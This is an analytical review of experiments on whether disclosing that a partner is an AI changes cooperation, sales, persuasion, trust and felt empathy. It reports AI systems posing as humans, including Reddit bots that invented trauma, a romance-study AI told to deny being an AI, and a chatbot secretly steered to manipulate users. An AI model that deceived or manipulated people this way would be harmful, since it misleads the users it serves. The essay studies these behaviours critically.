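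S#'s messages were useful because they were usually true. It typically carried out the plans it proposed and kept cooperating once cooperation was established. Many human players broke their word or defected after several rounds of cooperation, and almost all who abandoned established cooperation lost money as a result. Two copies of S# therefore cooperated more than two humans did. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well if everyone had been as loyal and honest as S#.

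The computer interface hid every partner's identity, and many players took S# for a human. The ready-made messages probably contributed to this mistake, since they removed any difference in wording between humans and machines. The experiment shows that talking helps an undisclosed machine, but labelling S# as a machine might have removed some of the benefit, as it did for S++.

### Warmth and competence

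People also judge a partner by what it does. Psychologists have found that people judge others on warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can achieve what they want). In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tested whether these judgements affect which artificial agents people want to play with.

Their 501 participants played Coins, a game in which two players move around a small room picking up coins in their two colours. In the basic version, a player earns 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs the other player 2 points. The researchers trained some agents to increase only their own score and others to increase both players' scores. They also made half of the agents clumsy by replacing many of their moves. Participants rated the agents trained to increase both scores much warmer than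 the others, and the clumsy agents somewhat less competent than the rest.

In the final study, 301 people played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Each extra point in the agent's warmth rating, on a five-point scale, roughly doubled the odds that they would stay with it, which would raise an even chance to about 68%. The competence rating made no clear difference. Together, the two ratings predicted people's choices better than their score with the agent did.

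In the two earlier studies, participants compared several agents, and they liked an agent slightly less the more competent it seemed, once its warmth was taken into account. McKee and colleagues did not expect this result and left its explanation to later research. A likely reason is that a selfish agent can take more of a participant's coins if it is skilful. Consistent with this, participants preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady selfish one.

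The agents never spoke, so people judged their warmth from how they played. A disclosed AI can therefore seem warm without imitating a human. But people who chose to play with a warm agent again did not necessarily mean to treat it well, since someone who planned to exploit it would also have chosen to keep it. Some participants felt guilty about taking coins from the generous agents, which McKee and colleagues contrast with Karpus's finding that people readily exploit benevolent AI. Another participant said that a cautious agent seemed "easy to pick on".

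### Kindness with and without conditions

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested whether openly artificial agents could earn people's cooperation by talking, and whether kindness was the best way. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time. Before choosing whether to cooperate, each player sent two messages in their own words. Some played with other students and others with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers told half of the groups whether their partners were "humans" or "intelligent machines", and told the other half only that partners could be either.

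The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. The cooperative persona aimed to help its partner, and the selfish one cared only about its own score. The fair persona balanced its own interest against the common interest, with a slight preference for its own. All three had the same instructions for reasoning about the game and writing persuasive messages.

| Labelled partner | How often the agent kept its promises | Participants' cooperation, compared with human partners |
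|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI | Always | Lower by 0.52 standard deviations |
| Fair AI | Usually | No significant difference (0.11 lower) |
| Selfish AI | Often broke them | Lower by 0.97 standard deviations |

Only the fair agents did about as well as humans. But with roughly 144 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a machine penalty of up to about a third of a standard deviation, which is larger than the penalty in Dvorak's prisoner's dilemma. Participants more often agreed to cooperate with fair agents than with humans, but they generally broke their promises more often when the partner was a machine. Conversation may therefore have made up for some of the machine penalty without removing its cause.

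Participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than humans, so mistrust cannot explain why these agents did worse. The payoffs given earlier may explain it. Defecting gains a player 2 points against a partner who cooperates but only 1 against a partner who defects, so the temptation to defect is greater when the partner is certain to cooperate. These participants also never met the same partner again. The researchers asked participants to estimate how often others in their group had cooperated. Among those who had met cooperative agents, some expected people to return the kindness and others expected people to exploit it. Those who had met fair agents gave the highest estimates of any group.

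Wang and colleagues conclude that occasional broken promises helped the fair agents, because people respect a partner who cooperates but stops when others do not. Their evidence is weak. Both players chose at the same time and never met again, so an agent that broke a promise was not punishing its partner for anything the partner had done in that round. The personas also wrote different messages, which may explain why the fair agents succeeded.

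#### A partner that remembers

A more recent experiment suggests that an AI can earn cooperation without breaking promises if it can respond to bad treatment. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 participants at two British universities played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most played with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew that it was an AI chatbot. Each participant played seven games, and after every round there was an 80% chance of another round, so games lasted five rounds on average.

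| Partner and chat | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |
| Human, chat before every round | 76% |

A single conversation at the start raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. Participants cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a human. Over the whole experiment, cooperation was about 8 points higher with the AI, a difference close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the gap shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

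The payoffs help explain why one conversation was enough. Each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. The table shows a player's average total for a game in which each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects.

| | Partner cooperates until a defection | Partner always defects |
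|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates until a defection** | 150 | 68 |
| **Player always defects** | 105 | 85 |

If *p* is the probability that the partner is willing to cooperate, cooperating is better when

150*p* + 68(1 − *p*) > 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above 17/62, or about 27%, so even a slightly hopeful player should cooperate. Players had good reason for hope, because in the games without chat the AI cooperated in the first round at least 98% of the time and usually copied its partner's last move after that. Yet cooperation broke down in 64% of those games, and the human was almost always the first to defect. These players lost money by trying to exploit an AI that retaliated. In the chats, the AI often explained its rule, for example that it would cooperate as long as its partner did, so participants didn't have to learn this by losing points.

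GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, even in the games with chat, so a partner can be dependable and still earn cooperation. Exploiting it did not benefit its partners, unlike exploiting Wang's cooperative agents. It was also more forgiving than it claimed to be. When chat was available before every round, 98% of statements about returning cooperation matched what the speaker then did, compared with 50% of threats to punish a defection. These figures mostly describe the AI's behavior, because the published percentages imply that it made about 98% of both kinds of statement. Anwar and Georgalos combine the humans' messages with the AI's and present the result as participants keeping their promises and bluffing with their threats.

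The comparison between AI and human partners mixes the effect of the label with other differences. The human partners defected more often than the AI, so participants had less reason to cooperate with them. A human who defected as rarely as the AI might have earned more cooperation than it did. The participants with human partners also attended a different university from those who chatted with the AI, and their chats were shorter. The experiment is good evidence that an openly artificial agent can earn as much cooperation as an ordinary human partner, but it does not show whether the label reduced cooperation.

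### The same understanding used against people

Dafoe and colleagues accept that research on cooperation could also make machines better at coercion, which they define as getting something from others through threats or force. Understanding what people want also reveals their weaknesses. An agent that has learned to send messages others believe can use that skill to deceive them. The ability to make believable promises also makes threats believable, and understanding institutions can help someone manipulate them to benefit a narrow group.

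Suppose the garage has an AI agent too, and it learns from the conversation that the client needs the car for a hospital appointment on Thursday. It could schedule the repair sooner or double the price, and both require the same understanding of the client. Manipulation, which Dafoe's team discuss less than coercion, also depends on this kind of understanding. An agent that makes a customer feel guilty about disappointing their children must first understand how much the children's opinion matters to the customer.

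*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Under one of them, social cognition, it lists four social skills together: cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. It notes that deception and persuasion could be considered harmful depending on the context. Allan Dafoe, the lead author of the 2020 paper, also co-wrote the framework.

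Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and their framework measures only what it can do. A high score for social cognition would not show whether a system was a good negotiating partner or a dangerous one. Their list is also a proposal about what to test, not evidence that the four skills always develop together. If someone found a way to train cooperation without deception, the argument that cooperation brings deception with it would be much weaker.

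Dafoe and colleagues give two reasons to expect that more skill at cooperating will be good overall. The first is that gains in cooperation add up, because each side benefits when the other becomes a better partner. Gains in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched. The second reason is that, historically, larger cooperative groups have tended to outdo smaller parasitic ones.

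The first reason depends on both sides improving, and Dafoe and colleagues limit their claim to skills that are broadly distributed. A company's agent can learn from a very large number of calls, while the person who answers has no comparable training. People could close some of the gap by using agents of their own, as the client in the example does, but a person who answers the phone alone lacks that help. The argument that the two sides' improvements cancel out is therefore least convincing when a company's agent talks with an individual person.

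### Whether honesty about identity separates the two uses

These experiments give little evidence that disclosure separates cooperative agents from exploitative ones, or that people can trust a machine because it says what it is. S# hid its identity but reliably kept its word. Wang's selfish agents were openly artificial in the groups with labels. They got participants to agree to cooperate about as often as human partners did, and then frequently defected. Even the fair agents sometimes broke one of the two norms that Dafoe and colleagues suggest, though they followed the other by being open about what they were.

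The agents' aims made a much larger difference. Wang's three personas used the same model, played the same game and had the same instructions to persuade. The researchers changed only the description of what each agent cared about, yet one agent always kept its promises and another often broke them. The selfish agents were socially skilled, since participants found them about as intelligent as humans and readily made agreements with them.

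Whether a selfish agent exploits its partners also depends on its incentives. S# judged its strategies by its own payoff, much as Wang's selfish agents did. But S# played many rounds with the same partner, who could stop cooperating if it cheated, whereas the selfish agents met a new partner every round and lost nothing by breaking a promise. The two systems differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits the basic theory of repeated games. For example, a garage's agent has more reason to treat a regular customer fairly than a driver who has broken down while passing through.

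An agent's willingness to admit it is an AI is better evidence that it is honest about other things when the admission puts it at a disadvantage. Dafoe and colleagues explain that when interests conflict, people can learn more from costly signals, which are actions that a dishonest party would lose too much by copying. If people treat labelled machines worse at first, an honest agent with regular customers can recover from this over time, but a swindler who calls each person once cannot. Disclosure would then be some evidence of good intentions. It would be weaker evidence if conversation removed the penalty within minutes, or if the law required everyone to disclose, because a swindler would then lose almost nothing by disclosing.

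To judge an agent's aims and incentives, a person needs to know whom it works for and what it gains from the deal. If an agent says "I'm an AI, and the garage pays me a share of every repair I sell", the client has a reason to get a second quote. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot likewise lost much of its influence once people knew its purpose. But the client still has to take the agent's word for its aims. Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for tools that help cooperation more than coercion, such as reputation systems, trusted mediators and contracts that take effect only when both sides agree. A written quote that the garage must honour protects the client even if the agent is selfish, because the agent can't raise the price after learning about the hospital appointment.

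## Undisclosed machines in selling, persuasion and fraud

A company that sells by phone can measure the machine penalty by the sales it loses when customers know they are talking to a machine. The more influence a machine gains when people think it is human, the stronger the company's reason to hide its machines. Whether political campaigns and fraudsters have the same reason also depends on how large that gain is.

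### Sales calls

An early field experiment found that the gain can be very large. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, worked with a financial company in Asia that phoned more than 6,200 customers with a sales offer. According to Leeuwis, in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, these customers had good credit and had nearly paid off a loan, and the caller offered to renew it on special terms for 24 hours. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to one of six kinds of caller:

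- a human from the bottom fifth of the company's sales staff
- a human from the top fifth
- a voice chatbot that never disclosed what it was
- the chatbot, disclosing at the start of the call
- the chatbot, disclosing once the customer had decided
- the chatbot, disclosing at the very end

When customers were not told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as the best staff and four times as much as the weakest. Telling them at the start cut its sales by 79.7%, to about the level of the weakest staff.

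Hang-ups explain only part of the drop in sales. More than 56% of customers hung up after the disclosure, before hearing the offer. If the roughly 44% who stayed had been as willing to buy as the average customer of the undisclosed chatbot, the disclosed chatbot would have made about 44 sales for every 100 the undisclosed one made from the same number of calls, but it made only about 20.

The customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a prejudice against machines, because the chatbot was equally competent whether or not customers knew what it was. Their experiment measured loans sold, though, and some people are better off refusing a loan that they have 24 hours to accept, so the lost sales certainly cost the company money but did not necessarily harm the customers.

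Luo and colleagues suggest disclosing later in the call to limit the loss of sales. Leeuwis reports that the chatbot sold almost as well as the best staff when it disclosed only after the customer had decided. Late disclosure helps with accountability but does nothing for consent. The fall of nearly 80% in purchases is strong evidence that the caller's identity was material to customers' decisions, as Marchegiani's argument requires, and a company that withholds it until after the sale does so because it affects those decisions.

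A newer field experiment found that disclosure had a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied calls from a chatbot dispatcher to 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. This result is not directly comparable with the fall in loan sales, because a driver who responds has not yet committed to anything. The drivers also had a reason to listen, since the platform brings them work.

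Xu's team also gave the chatbot interjections and filler words, like the "um"s in Google Duplex. These raised the response probability by 5.6% and made conversations about 25% longer. They still improved performance when the chatbot disclosed what it was. This gives some support to Google's defence of Duplex, since a company can get at least some of the benefit of a natural voice without hiding that the speaker is a machine.

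In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field study of AI sales agents on websites, both AI agents identified themselves in the greeting and again on request, in line with Californian and EU law. The study can therefore compare two disclosed agents, but it can't measure what either would have gained by concealing that it was an AI. Such laws make Luo's experiment hard to repeat in California and the EU. Luo's result may also be out of date, because customers in the experiment who had experience of AI reacted less badly to disclosure, and far more people have that experience now.

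### The same argument under different labels

Earlier research on persuasion gave mixed results. A survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. In another, disclosure made the source seem less competent but did not change how people rated its advice or whether they intended to use it. People's opinion of an argument does not reliably predict whether it changes their minds, so newer experiments measure their views before and after.

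In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers corrected any factual errors in the messages. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, another that a human policy expert wrote it, and told a third group nothing about the author.

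Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance, and about the same with the AI label as with no label. Unlike in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, most readers learned something new from the AI label. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought that an AI had written the message, compared with 95% of those who saw the AI label.

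The experiment rules out a collapse like the one in loan sales, but not a modest loss. Based on the 95% confidence intervals, the AI label could have reduced the effect by up to 2.89 points compared with the human label (30% of the average effect) and up to 1.73 points compared with no label (18%). The first comparison is relevant to a machine that poses as a human, and the second to a law requiring labels on text that now has none. Older participants responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one. Both labels also described the author as an expert, so a plain "AI-generated" label might have impressed people less.

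Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested the same question in conversation. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and OpenAI's GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. Some participants thought they were talking with an AI, while the researchers told others it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and neither the "expert" label nor a more human-like writing style made a significant difference.

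The word "expert" only implied that the AI was human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the people in that group clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

A more recent experiment found the opposite. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited 554 British and American participants with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Some debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which was labelled as either an AI or a human. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI and 13 among those who thought their partner was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People also considered their partner less neutral, and more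 of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, when it was labelled as an AI. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, because people might find it less humiliating to be corrected by a machine.

The true difference may be smaller. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left roughly 180 in that group. People who saw through the deception may have been harder to persuade. If their confidence fell by 7 points, as the AI group's did, including them would shrink the gap from 6 points to 4. If it did not fall at all, the gap would be less than 2 points.

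Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from Boissin's. People may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health, and they may have become warier of AI since the earlier experiment. Both are plausible, but testing the first would require an experiment that varies both the topic and the label, and testing the second would require repeating the same experiment over several years. The evidence so far suggests that posing as a human makes an AI little more persuasive about distant policies but may make it much more persuasive about personal beliefs.

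### Why a label can cut sales and leave arguments intact

Luo's customers could hang up, and most of those who heard an early disclosure did. But in the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to read a message or finish a conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who required at least two rounds of chat, acknowledge that their design could not show whether people would have avoided the chatbot altogether. Outside the laboratory, a label might therefore weaken a political campaign by driving people away, even if those who stayed found the arguments just as convincing.

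The customers who stayed on the line also bought less, so hang-ups explain only part of the effect. A borrower relies on the seller to understand their situation and explain the terms correctly, and the label changed what customers thought of the seller's knowledge and empathy. But a reader who sees evidence for a policy can judge it without trusting the author. Gallegos and colleagues think this is why the label did not make their messages less persuasive, since the AI had written them to be logical and factual.

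*Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) found in two experiments that labels on AI-generated images reduced people's belief in the claims in them by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of an event is evidence because a camera was there, so a label that reveals there was no camera removes the evidence. But a label doesn't change the quality of an argument, such as one for letting colleges pay athletes.

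People also have more reason to be careful about the source when they are about to act, such as by taking out a loan they must repay, than when they answer a survey. The evidence that they are more careful is mixed. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, a meta-analysis of 121 experiments by Huang and Wang found that AI sources were as effective as humans at changing attitudes and actual behaviour, but less effective at changing intentions. If people discounted machines whenever they had to act, AI sources should also have been less effective at changing behaviour.

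These explanations are tentative because they compare phone calls in Asia before 2020 with text experiments in Britain and the United States several years later. If they are right, hiding a machine will matter most when its argument rests on who it claims to be. Gallegos and colleagues similarly predict in a 2025 preprint that a label would put an AI at a greater disadvantage if its messages were personal and sounded human.

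### Invented people on Reddit

By then, researchers from the University of Zurich had already used that style on people who had not agreed to take part. For several months they secretly ran AI bots on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. The forum had 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025), and the bots posted more than 1,700 comments, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

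404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes bots that invented personal histories to support their arguments, posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a separate AI searched people's posting histories for clues to their age, race, gender, location and politics so that the bots could tailor their replies.

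A bot that calls itself a Black man is claiming to be human, so these comments were identity denials even though nobody had asked. The bots also gave invented experiences as reasons to agree with them. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the bots had invented people "all to try and win an argument". He compared them with a bot that Meta had released in Facebook groups, which claimed to have a child at a New York school programme. Meta had at least labelled that bot as AI, so parents had the information they needed to ignore its false story.

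The researchers eventually told the forum's moderators about the experiment, as the study had planned, and sent them a draft of the results. The moderators informed users in April 2025. In a post quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, they wrote, "We think this was wrong," and rejected the excuse that nobody had done such an experiment before. PC Gamer described the users as outraged. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that other researchers had already studied the risk of manipulation by AI extensively.

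The university stood by its approval of the study, but the principal investigator received a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and issued formal legal demands against the researchers.

Users had several reasons to be angry: hidden machines, invented trauma, profiling, and an experiment they had not consented to. Many would also have been angry at a human who pretended to be a rape survivor to win a debate. The reaction is therefore good evidence that people object to this combination, but weaker evidence of how they would react to an undisclosed bot that argued honestly.

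PC Gamer reported the draft's finding that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. This doesn't show how much the bots gained from concealment, because the researchers ran no labelled bots for comparison. The bots also had false biographies and information about their targets, which could have contributed too.

### A week of trust in a hidden machine

Deception can do more damage in a relationship, where someone may come to value the other person as well as believe them. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, as part of research on romance scams. They invited people to a study of how relationships form online, and 22 completed it. Each participant texted with two partners for seven days, believing both were human. One was a trained human operator, and the other was an AI that the researchers had instructed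 to deny that it was an AI.

Participants reported trusting the AI more than the human, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. They also sent the AI most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. 46% agreed when the AI asked, compared with 18% for the human operators.

With 22 participants, these figures represent about ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle, and some people may have wanted one more than the other.

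The setting differed from real fraud too. Gressel and colleagues drew most participants from a university community and asked them to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the AI did not have to win their attention. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The human operators had only six hours of training, so experienced criminals might have done better against the AI.

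Some participants briefly suspected the AI during the week, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its answers and accepted its explanation. After the researchers revealed that it was an AI, this participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Another found the AI's company "almost addictive".

Once they knew that one of their partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpreted oddities they had explained away at the time. But participants did far better than chance, so the week of messages must have contained useful clues. Jones and Bergen's interrogators also knew that one partner was a machine, but often chose wrongly after 15 minutes. A long relationship may give people enough evidence to recognise a machine, if something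 prompts them to look.

No participant knowingly befriended an AI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of concealment from the AI's skill as a companion. Participants praised it for listening well and being positive, which a disclosed AI could also do, and some might have trusted it just as much if they had known it was an AI. But the participant who lost a "new friend" had also valued the friend being a real person, which an honest AI could not have offered.

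Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam organisations, many of whom had been trafficked. They concluded that these organisations already use AI widely, although experienced humans still handle the stage at which victims lose their money. Such organisations would ignore a rule requiring them to disclose it when a victim is talking to a machine.

### Exposing motives and tactics

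People who know they are talking to an AI can still misjudge its purpose. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest one, so that warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 28%.

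People who read that warning wrote more and argued back more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also argued back more when they knew the chatbot's purpose, and they wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. But DiGiuseppe and Robison had instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful while it defended the consensus among economists, so their warning made people more resistant to accurate information.

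Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested warnings about a manipulative chatbot. Their 488 American participants asked an AI for advice on a subject such as managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed the AI to steer people towards a harmful choice, using manipulative tactics when these would help it do so.

About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The rest used DISARM, an interface that interrupted the chat after the AI's third reply with a warning that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a tagged reply to see the relevant words highlighted and read an explanation of the tactic and its possible hidden aim.

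| Average result | Ordinary chat | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the belief the AI was promoting (0–100 scale) | 15.30 | 3.30 |
| Trust that the AI had good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rating of the advice as biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Rise in confidence in their own answer (0–100 scale) | 11.15 | 10.73 |

DISARM reduced the AI's influence on beliefs by 78%. This is good evidence for a central premise of the hidden-influence account of manipulation, that people can guard against an influence once they know about it. An AI label could not have had this effect, because everyone had come to the chat for an AI's advice.

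The effect on behaviour is less certain. People who used DISARM were less inclined to act on the advice, by 0.52 standard deviations, but their trust in the AI's intentions fell by 0.84. Smith and colleagues measured only what people planned to do, so nobody knows whether the warnings would have kept anyone from a bad investment.

Most conversations did not become confrontational, even with the warnings. Of the 1,927 messages from people who used DISARM, 40.5% showed no resistance, 28.4% disputed the content of the advice, and only 4.6% challenged the AI's motives. The more often people went along with the AI, the further they tended to shift towards its aim, but this correlation does not show that arguing back protected anyone. Some people may have stayed polite while privately discounting what they read.

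At the end of the study, the researchers told both groups what the AI had been trying to do. Both groups then trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. People who discover that one machine is manipulative may therefore become warier of others that aren't, much as Dennett feared that fake people would make us warier of real ones.

DISARM also relied on the AI to record which tactic it planned to use before writing each reply. It would lack this record in ordinary use, since a company that manipulates its customers has no reason to publish its AI's plans. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them hardly more than chance would predict. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise that statements of purpose can also be false, and argue that such disclosures should be binding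 and open to audit.

Participants who used DISARM ended up trusting a manipulative AI less, as they should have, but Smith's team did not test it on an honest adviser. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning also made people resist a truthful AI. To find out whether DISARM improves trust calibration, researchers would have to test it with both manipulative and honest advisers, let it make occasional mistakes, and see whether people still take the good advice.

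## How knowing the source changes emotional support

Good financial advice is equally useful whoever gives it, but someone whose father has just died may want to know that another person is sorry. They might then have good reason to value a kind message less when it is labeled as coming from an AI, because it lacks the sympathy they wanted from another person.

### Kind words under two labels

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person got a reply from a human or from Microsoft's Bing Chat, labelled, sometimes falsely, as human or AI. They then rated how much the reply made them feel heard, understood and connected to the responder. The AI's replies scored higher than the humans', but people rated replies lower when they believed an AI had written them. The two effects roughly cancelled out.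 Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) that people who got true labels felt about equally heard by humans and by the AI.

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply to the participants' emotional situations, but the researchers labelled each reply as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones after reading them. The result held for different language models, reply lengths and delays.

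Some of Rubin's participants suspected, without any prompting, that the "human" had used AI to help write the reply. The more they suspected this, the less empathy and support they found in it. Similarly, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that readers rated medical advice no more empathic when told that a human and an AI had produced it together than when told that an AI had produced it alone. A doctor who admits to using AI for a first draft may therefore seem no warmer than one who has AI write the whole reply. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume that AI writes all of them. That would be a version of Dennett's worry about counterfeit people, since people would doubt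 even the messages their friends had written themselves.

Two 2026 papers test how general the label's effect is. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students trade answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. The partner's answers came from real students or from Google's PaLM 2, which had invented six students and answered as them. Participants showed how close they felt by choosing among nine pictures of two overlapping circles. The 334 people in the labelling test averaged 4.17 when they thought their partner was human and 3.72 when they thought it was an AI. They also wrote about 8% less to a partner labelled as AI.

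Closeness still grew by about 1.0 point over the conversation when the AI was openly labelled, compared with 1.3 when the same answers were labelled as human. The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The published averages imply that the AI label lowered the scores of the AI's answers by about 0.7 points and those of the real students' answers by about 0.2, but the difference between these two drops could easily be chance.

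The AI's advantage under the human label also depended on inventing personal experiences, which is how the Reddit bots gained credibility. Its answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and people felt closer to partners who disclosed more. But the treasured memories it shared were those of students who did not exist.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found the weakest effects. Their participants read advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it by humans and half by GPT-4, with a label attributing it to a human or an AI. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no significant difference to any rating, although every average was lower with the AI label. The researchers had excluded almost a third of the original sample for misremembering the label, so they repeated the experiment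 with 500 people and put the label on every page. This time the AI label lowered two of the four ratings.

| Experiment | What people rated | Drop with the AI label, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues | Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness to a conversation partner | about 0.25 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Overall quality of relationship advice | 0.26 |
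| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Whether the author shared the reader's feelings or situation | 0.21 |

These effects are small, and better writing can outweigh them. In Festor's first experiment, participants still rated correctly labelled AI advice higher for quality than correctly labelled human advice (3.91 against 3.64 out of 5). But they were judging advice meant for someone else, and a person going through a break-up may care much more about who is writing.

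### Effort, care and shared experience

The same sentence comforts people less when they think it came from a machine. One explanation is that human empathy requires sacrifice. A friend who stays up late to listen gives up sleep, while a chatbot gives up nothing. Another is that empathy signals care, which helps people know whom they can count on later. *Why your brain doesn't trust robot hugs* (2026), a blog post about a paper by Perry, says that AI empathy doesn't tell people where they stand in someone else's social world. A third explanation is that "I know how you feel" implies that the speaker has felt it.

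*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) provides the best evidence on effort. Participants imagined distressing events, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep. Before each reply, they chose whether it would come from a human or an AI, and the replies were always labelled truthfully. In the first three studies, they chose the human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies. The difference was about 0.2 points in the third, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other writers selected for their skill.

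Participants also thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, which fits poorly with the idea that people prefer human empathy because it looks like more work. But effort seemed to matter more when it came from a human. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with a rise of 1.00 in the empathy rating for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. This is only a correlation, and people may infer effort from a reply they already like. Participants had also chosen the source of every reply they rated, so some may have picked the AI mainly when they expected it to do well.

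The evidence on care and shared experience is more direct, because researchers changed the label and measured which judgements changed. Rubin's team found that the label mattered mostly for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. In Festor's second experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of whether the author had similar feelings or experiences, but did not significantly affect ratings of whether the author had recognised the reader's emotions. People seem fairly willing to believe that a machine has understood them, but less willing to believe that it has had similar experiences.

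They have good reason to doubt the second claim. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) examines AI replies written in the style of a support group for people who look after ill relatives. Members of such groups trust each other because they have done the same work, and an AI that uses their phrases draws on that trust without having done the work.

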